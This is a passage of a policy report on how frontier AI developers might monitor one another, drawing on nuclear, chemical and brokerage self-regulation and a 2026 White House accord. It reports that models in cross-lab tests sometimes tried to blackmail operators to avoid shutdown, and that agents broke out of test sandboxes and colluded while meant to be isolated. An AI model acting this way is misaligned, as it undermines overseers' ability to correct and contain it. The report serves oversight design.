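| | Nuclear utilities | Chemical companies | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | An accident at one plant could close others | A shared bad reputation | A catastrophe would hurt all, but lesser failures may help rivals |
| Government backstop | A regulator that can close plants | Pollution laws, but nobody to enforce the program's own rules | Newer and less settled powers |
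| Number of firms | 26 utilities | About 1,500 firms, of which 130 to 160 were members | About six leading American developers |
| Who sees the results | Executives, the insurer and sometimes the regulator | The association, which relied on self-assessment until 2005 | Mostly the developer and the evaluators it admits |
| Rivalry | Little, since most served their own region | Many sold competing products | Direct and intense |

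The fates of AI developers are only partly linked. A catastrophe caused by one would probably bring severe restrictions on all, as a second Three Mile Island might have done to the utilities. But an AI developer can win a rival's customers overnight, while a utility couldn't take over the customers of a disgraced plant in another state. Utilities also gained nothing from starting a reactor a month before their neighbours. And a shared reputation can push companies to improve their image instead of their conduct, as happened in the chemical industry.

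The regulatory backstop seems to matter more. INPO and Responsible Care both relied on embarrassing executives in private, but only INPO had its own inspectors and the backing of a regulator that could close a plant. A peer institute for AI could make better use of its regulator than INPO did at Peach Bottom if it had to report any failing grade within, say, 30 days. Under that rule, the NRC would have learned of Peach Bottom's failing grade of 5 about a year before it shut the plant. The NRC already had its own doubts by June 1986, so an early report might not have been enough, but the company would have found it harder to stall.

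With only six developers, a single institute could cover them all and none could escape notice. But inspectors would be harder to find. INPO could borrow them from 25 other utilities, which competed little with the one under inspection, while an AI institute could borrow from only five other leading developers, all direct rivals.

INPO's secrecy encourages staff to admit mistakes, but it leaves outsiders with little evidence that INPO works. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when nearly every firm in an industry joins a program at once, researchers have no one to compare the members with. The NRC also changed after Three Mile Island, so Rees's favorable verdict doesn't establish how much of the improvement INPO caused. Researchers could expose Responsible Care's failure only because the law made companies publish their emissions. A peer institute for AI could keep its interviews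 and grades confidential, but the law should require developers to report incidents publicly so that outsiders can tell whether the institute works.

Rivalry is the biggest obstacle to copying INPO. An engineer who spends two weeks inside a competitor's laboratory will learn commercially valuable information and remember it despite any confidentiality agreement. Competition law also often limits the penalties that rivals can impose on each other, as King and Lenox note. Rivalry could make inspectors stricter, since audit firms gave worse opinions when they reviewed competitors, but it also gives inspectors a reason to exaggerate. An AI institute could avoid some of these problems by having permanent staff examine unreleased models and training methods. It could use engineers on loan from rivals only for subjects such as security drills and incident response, where a developer reveals little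 to a competitor.

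## AI developers checking one another, and the White House Accord of 2026

Frontier AI developers have tested each other's models, shared some information about threats and made promises that each company mostly checks for itself. They have no body like the nuclear industry's institute, which sends its own inspectors into every plant. The White House Accord of September 2026 added outside auditors, but each company hires its own.

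### How companies scored on their 2023 promises

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined within about a year. Their promises included testing models before release, sharing information about risks and investing in protecting unreleased model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) scored all sixteen companies on 30 indicators, using only what they had made public.

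OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was only a little over 50 percent. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent.

A company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about it also scores zero, and some secrecy is sensible because the details would help thieves. The scores therefore measure how much outsiders can check more than how safe the companies are. Low scores are still a serious problem for enforcement. When nobody can check a promise, the detection probability *p* is close to zero, and no realistic fine *F* is large enough to meet the deterrence condition *p* × *F* ≥ 6.

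Vague wording makes the problem worse. A company that promised to "invest" in security has kept its word if it spends anything at all. Responsible Care's practices had the same weakness.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Several developers have since made their safety commitments depend partly on what their competitors do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 says that Google's adoption of some protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic went further in early 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped, the least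 careful ones would set the pace of development.

The companies have a point that if a reckless rival has already released a dangerous model, one developer's extra caution prevents little additional harm and may lose it a lot of business. Many players in the public goods experiments also based their contributions on what others gave, but they could see what everyone else had given. A developer has to judge its rivals from press reports and whatever those rivals publish, and it has a commercial reason to judge them harshly.

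Suppose each of six developers has a 5 percent chance per year of appearing to drop its safeguards, whether or not it really does. The chance that at least one of them appears to do so within three years is

1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 60 percent.

If the others then relax their own rules, each change gives the remaining developers another reason to do the same. A conditional promise would be much more reliable if a developer could relax it only after an independent body had confirmed the rival's breach, but none of the three policies requires this.

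### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

The best-documented case of peer monitoring among frontier developers took place in the summer of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their findings on 27 August. They tested the models through the interfaces that each company sells to software developers, and each company relaxed some of its own filters that would have interfered with the tests. Neither shared model weights, training records or an unreleased model.

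Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for flattery, willingness to help with misuse, attempts to preserve themselves and similar behaviour. It found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much too willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models. When given a strong incentive and a clear opportunity, every model tested from both companies at least sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator to avoid being shut down.

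OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both were good at putting the developer's instructions above a user's, but they were less resistant than OpenAI's o3 to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules. On factual questions chosen to provoke mistakes, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and got more wrong.

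These results are an encouraging sign that peer testers can be honest. Anthropic published a comparison that made a competitor's model look better than its own, which is hard to explain by either rivalry or mutual leniency. The exercise also showed that a rival's engineers can find real faults even with limited access.

However, the two companies tested how models behave, not whether either company had kept its safety commitments. An outsider who talks to a finished model can't tell whether its developer skipped a promised test during training. The tests also came too late to influence a release, and both companies had launched newer models by the time the results appeared.

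Access also depended on goodwill. Wired reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations, and it published the joint results later that month. But a developer that can withdraw a rival's access in a commercial dispute could also withdraw it after an embarrassing finding, unless the law required it to give testers access.

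### What developers tell each other

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and information sharing, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that attackers could exploit, worrying new capabilities, and threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model.

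This resembles INPO's practice of passing lessons from one plant to the others. A developer that learns how criminals got past a competitor's safeguards can fix its own before the same criminals target it. The company that shares the warning loses little, since the attackers threaten both companies.

A company that reports its own broken promise gives its rivals something to use against it. The Forum can't fine members, and it has no inspectors to find what they leave out of their reports. Membership is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the terms can stay out.

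Three developers held their own safety talks in September 2026. In Ostrom's experiments, talking helped even without enforcement, but the players could see how heavily the group had used the resource. Developers that agreed to slow down would have no comparable information about each other.

### Why antitrust law gets in the way

Rivals that agree to limit what they sell are behaving like a cartel, even if they do it for safety. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who lose money can sue for three times their loss. The legal risk to AI developers probably varies a lot with how they cooperate.

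| What developers do together | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Share warnings about hackers and thieves | Low |
| Test each other's released models | Low, if they keep prices and product plans out of it |
| Write a common safety test | Moderate, and higher if the test shuts out smaller competitors |
| Agree to delay models or limit training | High, because it restricts output |
| Jointly refuse to deal with a violator | High, because it resembles a boycott |

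The first row has official support. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Peer enforcement most needs the bottom two rows.

Good motives are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't let an industry decide that competition itself is unsafe. AI developers that agreed to slow down would be making a similar argument. They could distinguish their case by arguing that a catastrophe would hurt people who never bought the product, but they would be taking a considerable legal risk.

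The Court had already rejected a complete system of peer enforcement in 1941. A guild of dress designers sent shoppers to look for copies of its members' designs, as part of an effort to stop other firms from making them. It also held its own tribunals, fined members who broke its rules and organized boycotts of stores that sold copies. The Court found this illegal, partly because the guild had taken on the work of a government. An AI industry group that investigated a developer and then persuaded cloud companies to cut it off would look uncomfortably similar.

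Encouragement from the White House doesn't remove the antitrust risk. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that an arrangement did not become legal because officials knew about it or quietly approved of it. Congress can create an exemption, as it did in the Defense Production Act of 1950 for some voluntary agreements under government supervision. Without an exemption, developers can monitor each other fairly safely, but punishing each other is legally risky, so someone else has to impose the penalties.

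### Who discovered the failures of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their models reached systems outside a test. Anthropic reported four. The public learned of these cases largely because the companies disclosed them, and there is no sign that a rival developer uncovered any.

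The incidents took place in internal tests, which rivals can't observe, so it would be unfair to blame them for not catching the problems. Outsiders depended heavily on the companies' willingness to report, and nobody knows how many similar incidents went unreported.

METR, a non-profit evaluator, investigated the Hugging Face intrusion and published its findings in August. It concluded that agents that should have been isolated had communicated and cooperated, and it examined why. An outside investigator with the right access can therefore learn a great deal about a breach. But METR investigated after the damage was done, and a developer that wanted to hide a breach would be unlikely to invite an investigator in.

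Employees knew about some of the problems earlier. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the intrusion, but that these had no effect. Insiders also exposed the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom and the leak of inspection plans to KPMG.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. According to the Associated Press, the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communication with METR, and argued that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

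Outsiders can't tell from these statements whose account is right. A company needs to stop employees from passing on secrets, and a security breach could be dangerous. But the effect of the dismissals on other employees depends on what those employees believe happened. The three researchers said in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

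That effect could be large. Suppose 20 employees know about a breach and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it to an outside body. The chance that at least one reports it is 64 percent. If fear of dismissal halves each employee's chance of reporting to 2.5 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to 40 percent. In the five-developer example, the fine needed to deter the cheater is about 9 units when the detection probability is 64 percent, and 15 units when it is 40 percent.

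Protecting insiders is therefore a cheap way to improve detection. An overseer could give employees a confidential channel and state in advance which documents they may share through it. A company could still punish an employee who leaked a model's weights to a competitor, but not one who told the overseer about a skipped test. If evaluators work inside the company, staff also need to know they may speak freely to the evaluators.

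### What the Accord requires

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

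The whole document takes up two pages, one of them for signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording, which sets out "four layers of controls and audits":

- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
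- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law later.

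The weak point in the third layer is the phrase "as intended", because each company decides what it intends. If a developer's monitoring system is designed to examine only 1 percent of what its agents do, and reliably does so, an auditor can truthfully report that it works as intended, although 99 percent of the activity goes unchecked. Responsible Care's outside certificates had much the same flaw.

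The board committee may be more useful. INPO's president wrote to the directors responsible for Peach Bottom only after the regulator had shut the plant. An AI auditor who reports to a board committee from the start could reach the directors before a crisis. But the committee's power depends on who controls the company. Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes at Meta, so directors there would struggle to overrule him for more than a short time.

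The Accord's published wording mentions no penalty and doesn't require companies to publish what their auditors find. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

A company that breaks its word could still face some consequences. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, which might include a developer that falsely claimed to have been audited. However, Duball points out that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Investors could sue a listed company for making false statements about its safety controls, and OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face intrusion. State and European law also impose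 duties. All of these routes are slow, and they mostly apply after the harm has happened.

### Auditors by 31 December

The Accord had no deadlines at first. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on topics including "model control and accountability", according to Semafor's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He previously led the SEC, so he knows the problems of company auditing well.

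On 3 December the task force met the six companies and set dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance, according to Reuters' *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026). Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

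Awkwardly, companies have to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will check. An auditor hired on the last day of December would have only 31 days before the board's first review, so some committees will probably meet without any audit findings. They could still approve the standards and decide what the auditor should examine first.

The companies choose the auditors and pay them. This is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

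| | Gujarat after the reform | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | A central pool, at a fixed rate | The developer |
| Who re-checks the work | Independent engineers, for 20 percent of readings | Nobody, under the published terms |
| Who receives the report | The pollution regulator | The developer's board committee |

A frontier developer's auditor may be more careful than a small audit firm in Gujarat, because it has a bigger reputation to lose. An auditor with more clients also depends less on each one. If one firm audited all six signatories for equal fees, a quarrel with one would put about 17 percent of its income from this work at risk, compared with half for a firm that audited only two. The large accounting firms could afford to lose any of the six, but Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts despite being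 less dependent on its client.

The administration could ask the six companies to adopt the Gujarat rules, with the task force or another body assigning auditors from an approved list. This would require the companies' consent, since the Accord gives the government no power to compel them.

### The case for the Accord and the case against it

Supporters see the Accord as a flexible first step. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it "in many ways a positive step" that still leaves questions open. Zuckerberg described it as a start. Trump argued that outsiders would struggle to examine the models because they are so complex.

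The strongest argument for the Accord is that no federal law was about to take its place. Duball reports that Congress was deadlocked and the president opposed new legislation. The Accord at least requires each company to name people responsible for its controls, and a later law could build on the records they keep. The argument from complexity is weaker. Complexity means that inspectors need experts and access, but it doesn't justify letting developers choose the inspectors.

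Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, is sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing, and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive pressures that make developers take risks. The Accord does little about those pressures. As Rugaber and colleagues point out, the companies had also already adopted or promised some of its measures, so a company could comply without changing much.

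Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI systems. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. Schellman provides accredited AI audits, so it would probably benefit from stricter rules on who may do this work, but her question is still a good one, as the history of company auditing shows.

Qualified auditors are hard to find. The Accord accepts either an "auditor" or an "evaluator", but the two jobs require different skills. A security auditor can establish that a company follows its procedures but may not know how to test a model for dangerous abilities, while a specialist evaluator can run those tests but may not know how to audit a company. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating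 them, so even the specialists may be out of date.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. A government that chose the auditors could use this complaint to exclude competent ones for political reasons, and a developer could use it to reject a strict one. Published requirements for expertise and financial independence would make both kinds of exclusion harder.

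Anthropic's offer to let evaluators such as METR work inside the company raises the question of independence most sharply. Amodei wants them to check that the company keeps its commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators station inside large banks. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether this approach will create meaningful oversight.

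The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants.

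The most important point is that access is revocable. The comparison with banks is flawed because a bank can't expel its supervisor, while Anthropic could expel METR. METR's only real recourse would then be to tell the public. That threat has some force, because an abrupt expulsion would look terrible and might prompt Congress to act. But it works best against companies that care about their reputation for safety, and these need the least monitoring.

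The social ties are a less clear-cut problem, because people who understand frontier models mostly know each other, and an evaluator with no friends in the industry may also have little experience of it. Having a second organisation repeat some of METR's work would probably do more good than insisting on evaluators without such ties.

### Inspectors from a rival country

None of these arrangements covers Chinese developers. Whole-Lab Inspection, the most ambitious proposal for mutual monitoring, would have the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's AI developers. Each government would get direct evidence about the other side's work from inspectors with strong reason to look hard. Because the agreement would be between states, it would also avoid much of the antitrust problem that rival companies face when they monitor one another.

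The main attraction of peer monitoring is speed. Fudenberg and Koh's model implies that rivals may need to detect each other's progress within months to avoid a race. An inspector in the building every day could plausibly do so, while an intelligence agency watching from outside might not.

Rivals have hosted each other's inspectors before. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived next to a factory in Utah. Each side could keep up to 30 people at the other's site for up to 13 years. They checked what came out of the gates and had little need to see the work inside.

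AI is much harder to inspect this way. A missile is too big to leave a factory unnoticed, but a model's weights fit on a few small drives. To confirm that a company had limited its training or run a safety test, inspectors would have to look at computers, logs and perhaps code. Developers would object that the inspectors were learning how to catch up, as they would if the inspectors came from a rival company.

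Security officials would object too. An inspector could be a spy, recruit employees or find weaknesses that make it easier to steal a model later. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar worry through "managed access", which lets a site cover sensitive equipment, switch off computers and limit inspectors to rooms chosen at random. Managed access for AI could let inspectors put agreed questions to a locked computer that returns only yes or no. However, hiding more from inspectors also makes it easier for a developer to hide a breach.

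Inspectors can also check only the sites they know about. If they caught 90 percent of breaches at declared laboratories, but half of a country's frontier work took place in secret ones, they would catch only 45 percent overall. Records of chip sales and electricity use could help find large undeclared sites, though not necessarily in time.

Punishing violations would also be difficult, since no authority stands above the two governments. A country that caught the other cheating could publish the evidence, impose sanctions or abandon its own restraint, but abandoning restraint would restart the race that the inspections were supposed to prevent.

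The two governments have taken only a small step in this direction, agreeing in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump didn't want to cooperate much further, "because we're leading". A country that believes it is ahead has more secrets to lose by admitting inspectors, and may think it has less to gain from slowing its rival. If the gap narrowed, or an accident frightened both governments, the leading country could become more willing to cooperate.

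## The brokers' regulator FINRA and the AI bodies modelled on it

The White House Accord lets each developer pick its own auditor. Several other American proposals from 2026 are instead modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision.

### How FINRA works

A brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities, and so must the brokers it employs. More than 3,000 firms are members. Their fees fund a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's, according to Thomas. The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's governors to be independent of the industry, and the board currently has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

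FINRA writes most of the rules that govern its members' conduct, subject to the SEC's approval. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A major change goes through public comment first and often takes a few months.

FINRA's staff examine firms and investigate complaints. They can seek fines, repayment of customers, suspensions and permanent bars from the business. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Most penalties other than bars and expulsions don't take effect until the SEC has finished its review. That delay is tolerable in a dispute over a broker's commissions, but an AI model could do a lot of damage while its developer appeals.

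### The price-fixing scandal of 1994

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed it. Dealers there quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. Two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, reported in 1994 that for 70 of 100 large stocks the dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8, so the gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices was at least a quarter of a dollar. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged prices lost at least $250 to the dealers, while a gap of one eighth would have cost $125.

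After newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several of the largest stocks abruptly began to use odd eighths. Government investigators later found that dealers had kept the gaps wide by making angry phone calls to any dealer who narrowed one, or by refusing to trade with them. This peer punishment was effective, but it upheld a norm that harmed the public, much as players in the public goods experiments enforced a wasteful norm.

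In 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to enforce its own rules and for letting dealers influence its regulation. According to Thomas, the scandal also led the SEC to require seats for the public on the governing board. Outsiders, rather than the association, uncovered the practice using trading data, just as researchers exposed Responsible Care using the emissions data that chemical companies had to publish.

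### Madoff and the repeat offenders

Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member of FINRA, and Madoff had chaired Nasdaq. When his fraud collapsed in December 2008, his investment clients' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist. FINRA pointed out that it had no authority over investment advice, but its own 2009 review found that its examiners had missed warning signs at the brokerage.

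The SEC failed too. It received several detailed warnings over the years and investigated Madoff, but it did not check with independent record-keepers that his trades had taken place.

Thomas notes that FINRA created a whistleblower office after the fraud. Thomas also argues that a dozen AI companies would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers, among whom someone like Madoff can hide. That is true of the companies themselves, but a large developer can still hide a training run or an internal test. Madoff was also one of the best-known people in his industry, so he didn't escape detection by being obscure.

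Research on ordinary brokers suggests that FINRA is better at recording misconduct than at stopping it. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, studied American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015, using FINRA's published records. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but many soon found work at another firm, often one with a poor record.

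If 7 percent of advisers offend at five times the average rate, they account for about 35 percent of new misconduct. Barring all of them would leave nearly two thirds of new misconduct in place and end the careers of many who would not have offended again. The records include complaints that firms settled, which don't always involve wrongdoing. Even so, the high rate of repeat offences suggests that FINRA could have barred more people.

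The records also have gaps, because brokers can ask arbitrators to erase customers' complaints. In *Deleting Misconduct* (2021), Honigsberg and Jacob examined more than 6,000 such requests and found that most succeeded. Brokers who had complaints erased were over three times as likely as the average broker to offend later. Customers who had already settled had little reason to oppose a request, so arbitrators often heard only the broker's side. Since 2023, FINRA has required a unanimous decision by three specially trained arbitrators in many cases.

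An AI incident register could have the same problem. Once a developer has compensated a company that its model hacked, neither side gains from keeping the incident on record. The register's owner should therefore appoint someone to argue against deletion.

### The AI versions of 2026

By July 2026, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had agreed on the outline of a regulator, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). All three wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before release, and they wanted an American-led body that could set standards and limit access to dangerous systems. They differed on which existing body to copy, and Amodei preferred the aviation authority.

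Google proposed a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO) in June. According to Thomas (2026) in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, it borrowed FINRA's structure, including federal supervision. Hassabis followed in July with a personal plan for an industry-funded standards body. He wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AI with all of a human's cognitive abilities was probably only a few years away, and he wanted the body running before the end of 2026.

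The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, describes the review process, in which developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. FINRA has no comparable role, and a slowdown organised by competitors would be legally risky without an exemption from antitrust law.

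Days later, news emerged of a third plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes an independent regulator, reporting to the SEC, that would vet models for safety with the industry's input.

The administration never adopted such a body. It drafted an executive order for a regulator run jointly by government and industry, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese financial press article that draws on The Information's reporting. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reports that Zuckerberg advised the president against the idea. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among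 themselves before the government did more.

OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal (AFP, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. As of early December, they had not announced a launch.

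The Standards Authority would set rules for reporting incidents, support outside testing before release, certify auditors and specify how developers should carry out promises they have already made. The working group had not decided whether the body would test models itself. Candidates for senior posts reportedly included former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and, as a scientific adviser, METR's founder Beth Barnes, though the group had not approached everyone on its list.

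Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had not set out the body's enforcement powers. The table compares the plans with FINRA on the four questions from the opening section.

| Body | Who watches | Who pays | Who chooses the watcher | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Its own examiners | Member firms, through compulsory fees | A mostly independent board, under SEC rules | FINRA, with appeals to the SEC and courts |
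| Google's FARO | A federally supervised industry body | The industry, if it follows FINRA | A mixed board, if it follows FINRA | Not worked out |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, through tests before release | The industry | A board that includes eminent scientists | Eventually, the US could refuse release to untested models |
| Bessent proposal | An independent regulator reporting to the SEC | The industry, if it follows FINRA | Not public | Not public |
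| Standards Authority | Certified auditors, and perhaps its own testers | Not announced, presumably its founders | Its founders, at least initially | Nobody so far |

Unlike FINRA, the Standards Authority lacks compulsory membership and a government supervisor, which let FINRA punish a firm that would rather leave. Meta is not expected to be among the first companies it assesses. Without a law, any of its founders could also stop paying, which is the same problem the voluntary punishment fund has.

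The timing is also awkward, because unless the Standards Authority starts very soon, the Accord's signatories will have hired their auditors before anyone can certify those auditors.

### A board with an independent majority

Thomas's design is the most detailed of the FINRA-style plans, and he changed it between April and July 2026. In the April version, every member developer would have a seat on the board, developers would pay the fees, and the Frontier Model Forum would become the self-regulator. In the July version, developers would elect a limited number of governors, and independent governors would outnumber the elected ones by two or three.

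Elections make it harder for one company to push through a rule that mainly hurts its rivals. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas thinks the independent governors need judgment and experience with adversarial oversight more than scientific fame, and compares the ideal candidate to an activist investor.

An independent majority of two seats is fragile. On a board like FINRA's, with 12 public and 10 industry governors, a decision needs 12 votes, so industry governors who vote together need only two public governors to join them. They would still need only two if the public majority were three. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which public representatives acquire conflicts of interest over time. On a board like this, drift in just two public governors could change the outcome.

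Thomas's method of filling seats could also give the industry a majority on the board. An independent candidate would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents. This should produce independents whom the industry respects, but six of the ten industry governors could block every strict candidate. Two vacant independent seats would leave the sides level at ten each, and a third would give the industry a majority. Congress could prevent this by letting independent governors stay until their successors arrive, or by letting the supervisor fill any seat that stays empty for three months.

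### A charge on computing power

Thomas's July design would fund the self-regulator by charging companies that supply computing power, which would pass the charge on to their customers. The law would set minimum and maximum rates as a percentage of spending on computing. The self-regulator would propose its budget within those limits, and the supervisor would approve it.

If spending on computing were $300 billion a year and the permitted range were 0.05 to 0.15 percent of that, the body would receive between $150 million and $450 million a year. Thomas puts the annual pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million, so half the budget could employ between 75 and 225 of them.

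This charge improves on a levy paid by half a dozen developers because many more customers would contribute. A developer that bought a tenth of the computing would bear a tenth of the cost, compared with a sixth if six developers paid equal shares. Anyone running a foreign or freely downloadable model on American computers would contribute too. The revenue would grow with the industry without a new vote in Congress.

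The minimum rate would protect the body from the kind of cut the SEC imposed on the accounting oversight board only if the range between the minimum and maximum rates is narrow. In the example, a hostile supervisor could still cut the budget by two thirds by moving the rate from the maximum to the minimum.

Developers that own their data centres are harder to charge because no one bills them for the computing they use. Unless the law assigned a price to that computing, the levy would fall mainly on companies that rent, and large developers would have another reason to build their own data centres. The few companies that supply most of the computing, some of which are frontier developers, could also gain influence over the overseer.

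### Examiners, and a supervisor that can step in

Thomas complains that the other proposals don't explain who would check compliance or what would happen when a developer disputed a finding. In his version, examiners would review a developer's choice of data, training and monitoring after release. Models would have to pass safety evaluations even if the developer planned to use them only internally, where rivals and customers can't see them.

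The examiners would be separate from the technical staff who design the tests. This matters because developers would lend employees to the committees that draft the rules, so knowledge of the tests would probably reach the companies. Examiners could limit the damage by choosing for themselves what to check and telling nobody in advance. The leak of inspection plans to KPMG shows how much a company might want to know what will be checked.

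Each developer would also appoint safety officers, who would form a cross-company committee with direct access to the board. The body could license the officers who sign off on evaluations. Officers would then risk losing their licence if they approved a false report, and would keep their professional standing if their employer dismissed them. Licensing wouldn't replace legal protection for whistleblowers, which Thomas also recommends.

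Most disputes would end in a settlement aimed at fixing the problem. The self-regulator would impose lighter penalties, such as extra tests or stricter monitoring. The supervisor would concentrate on major violations that call for a large fine or the suspension of a released model.

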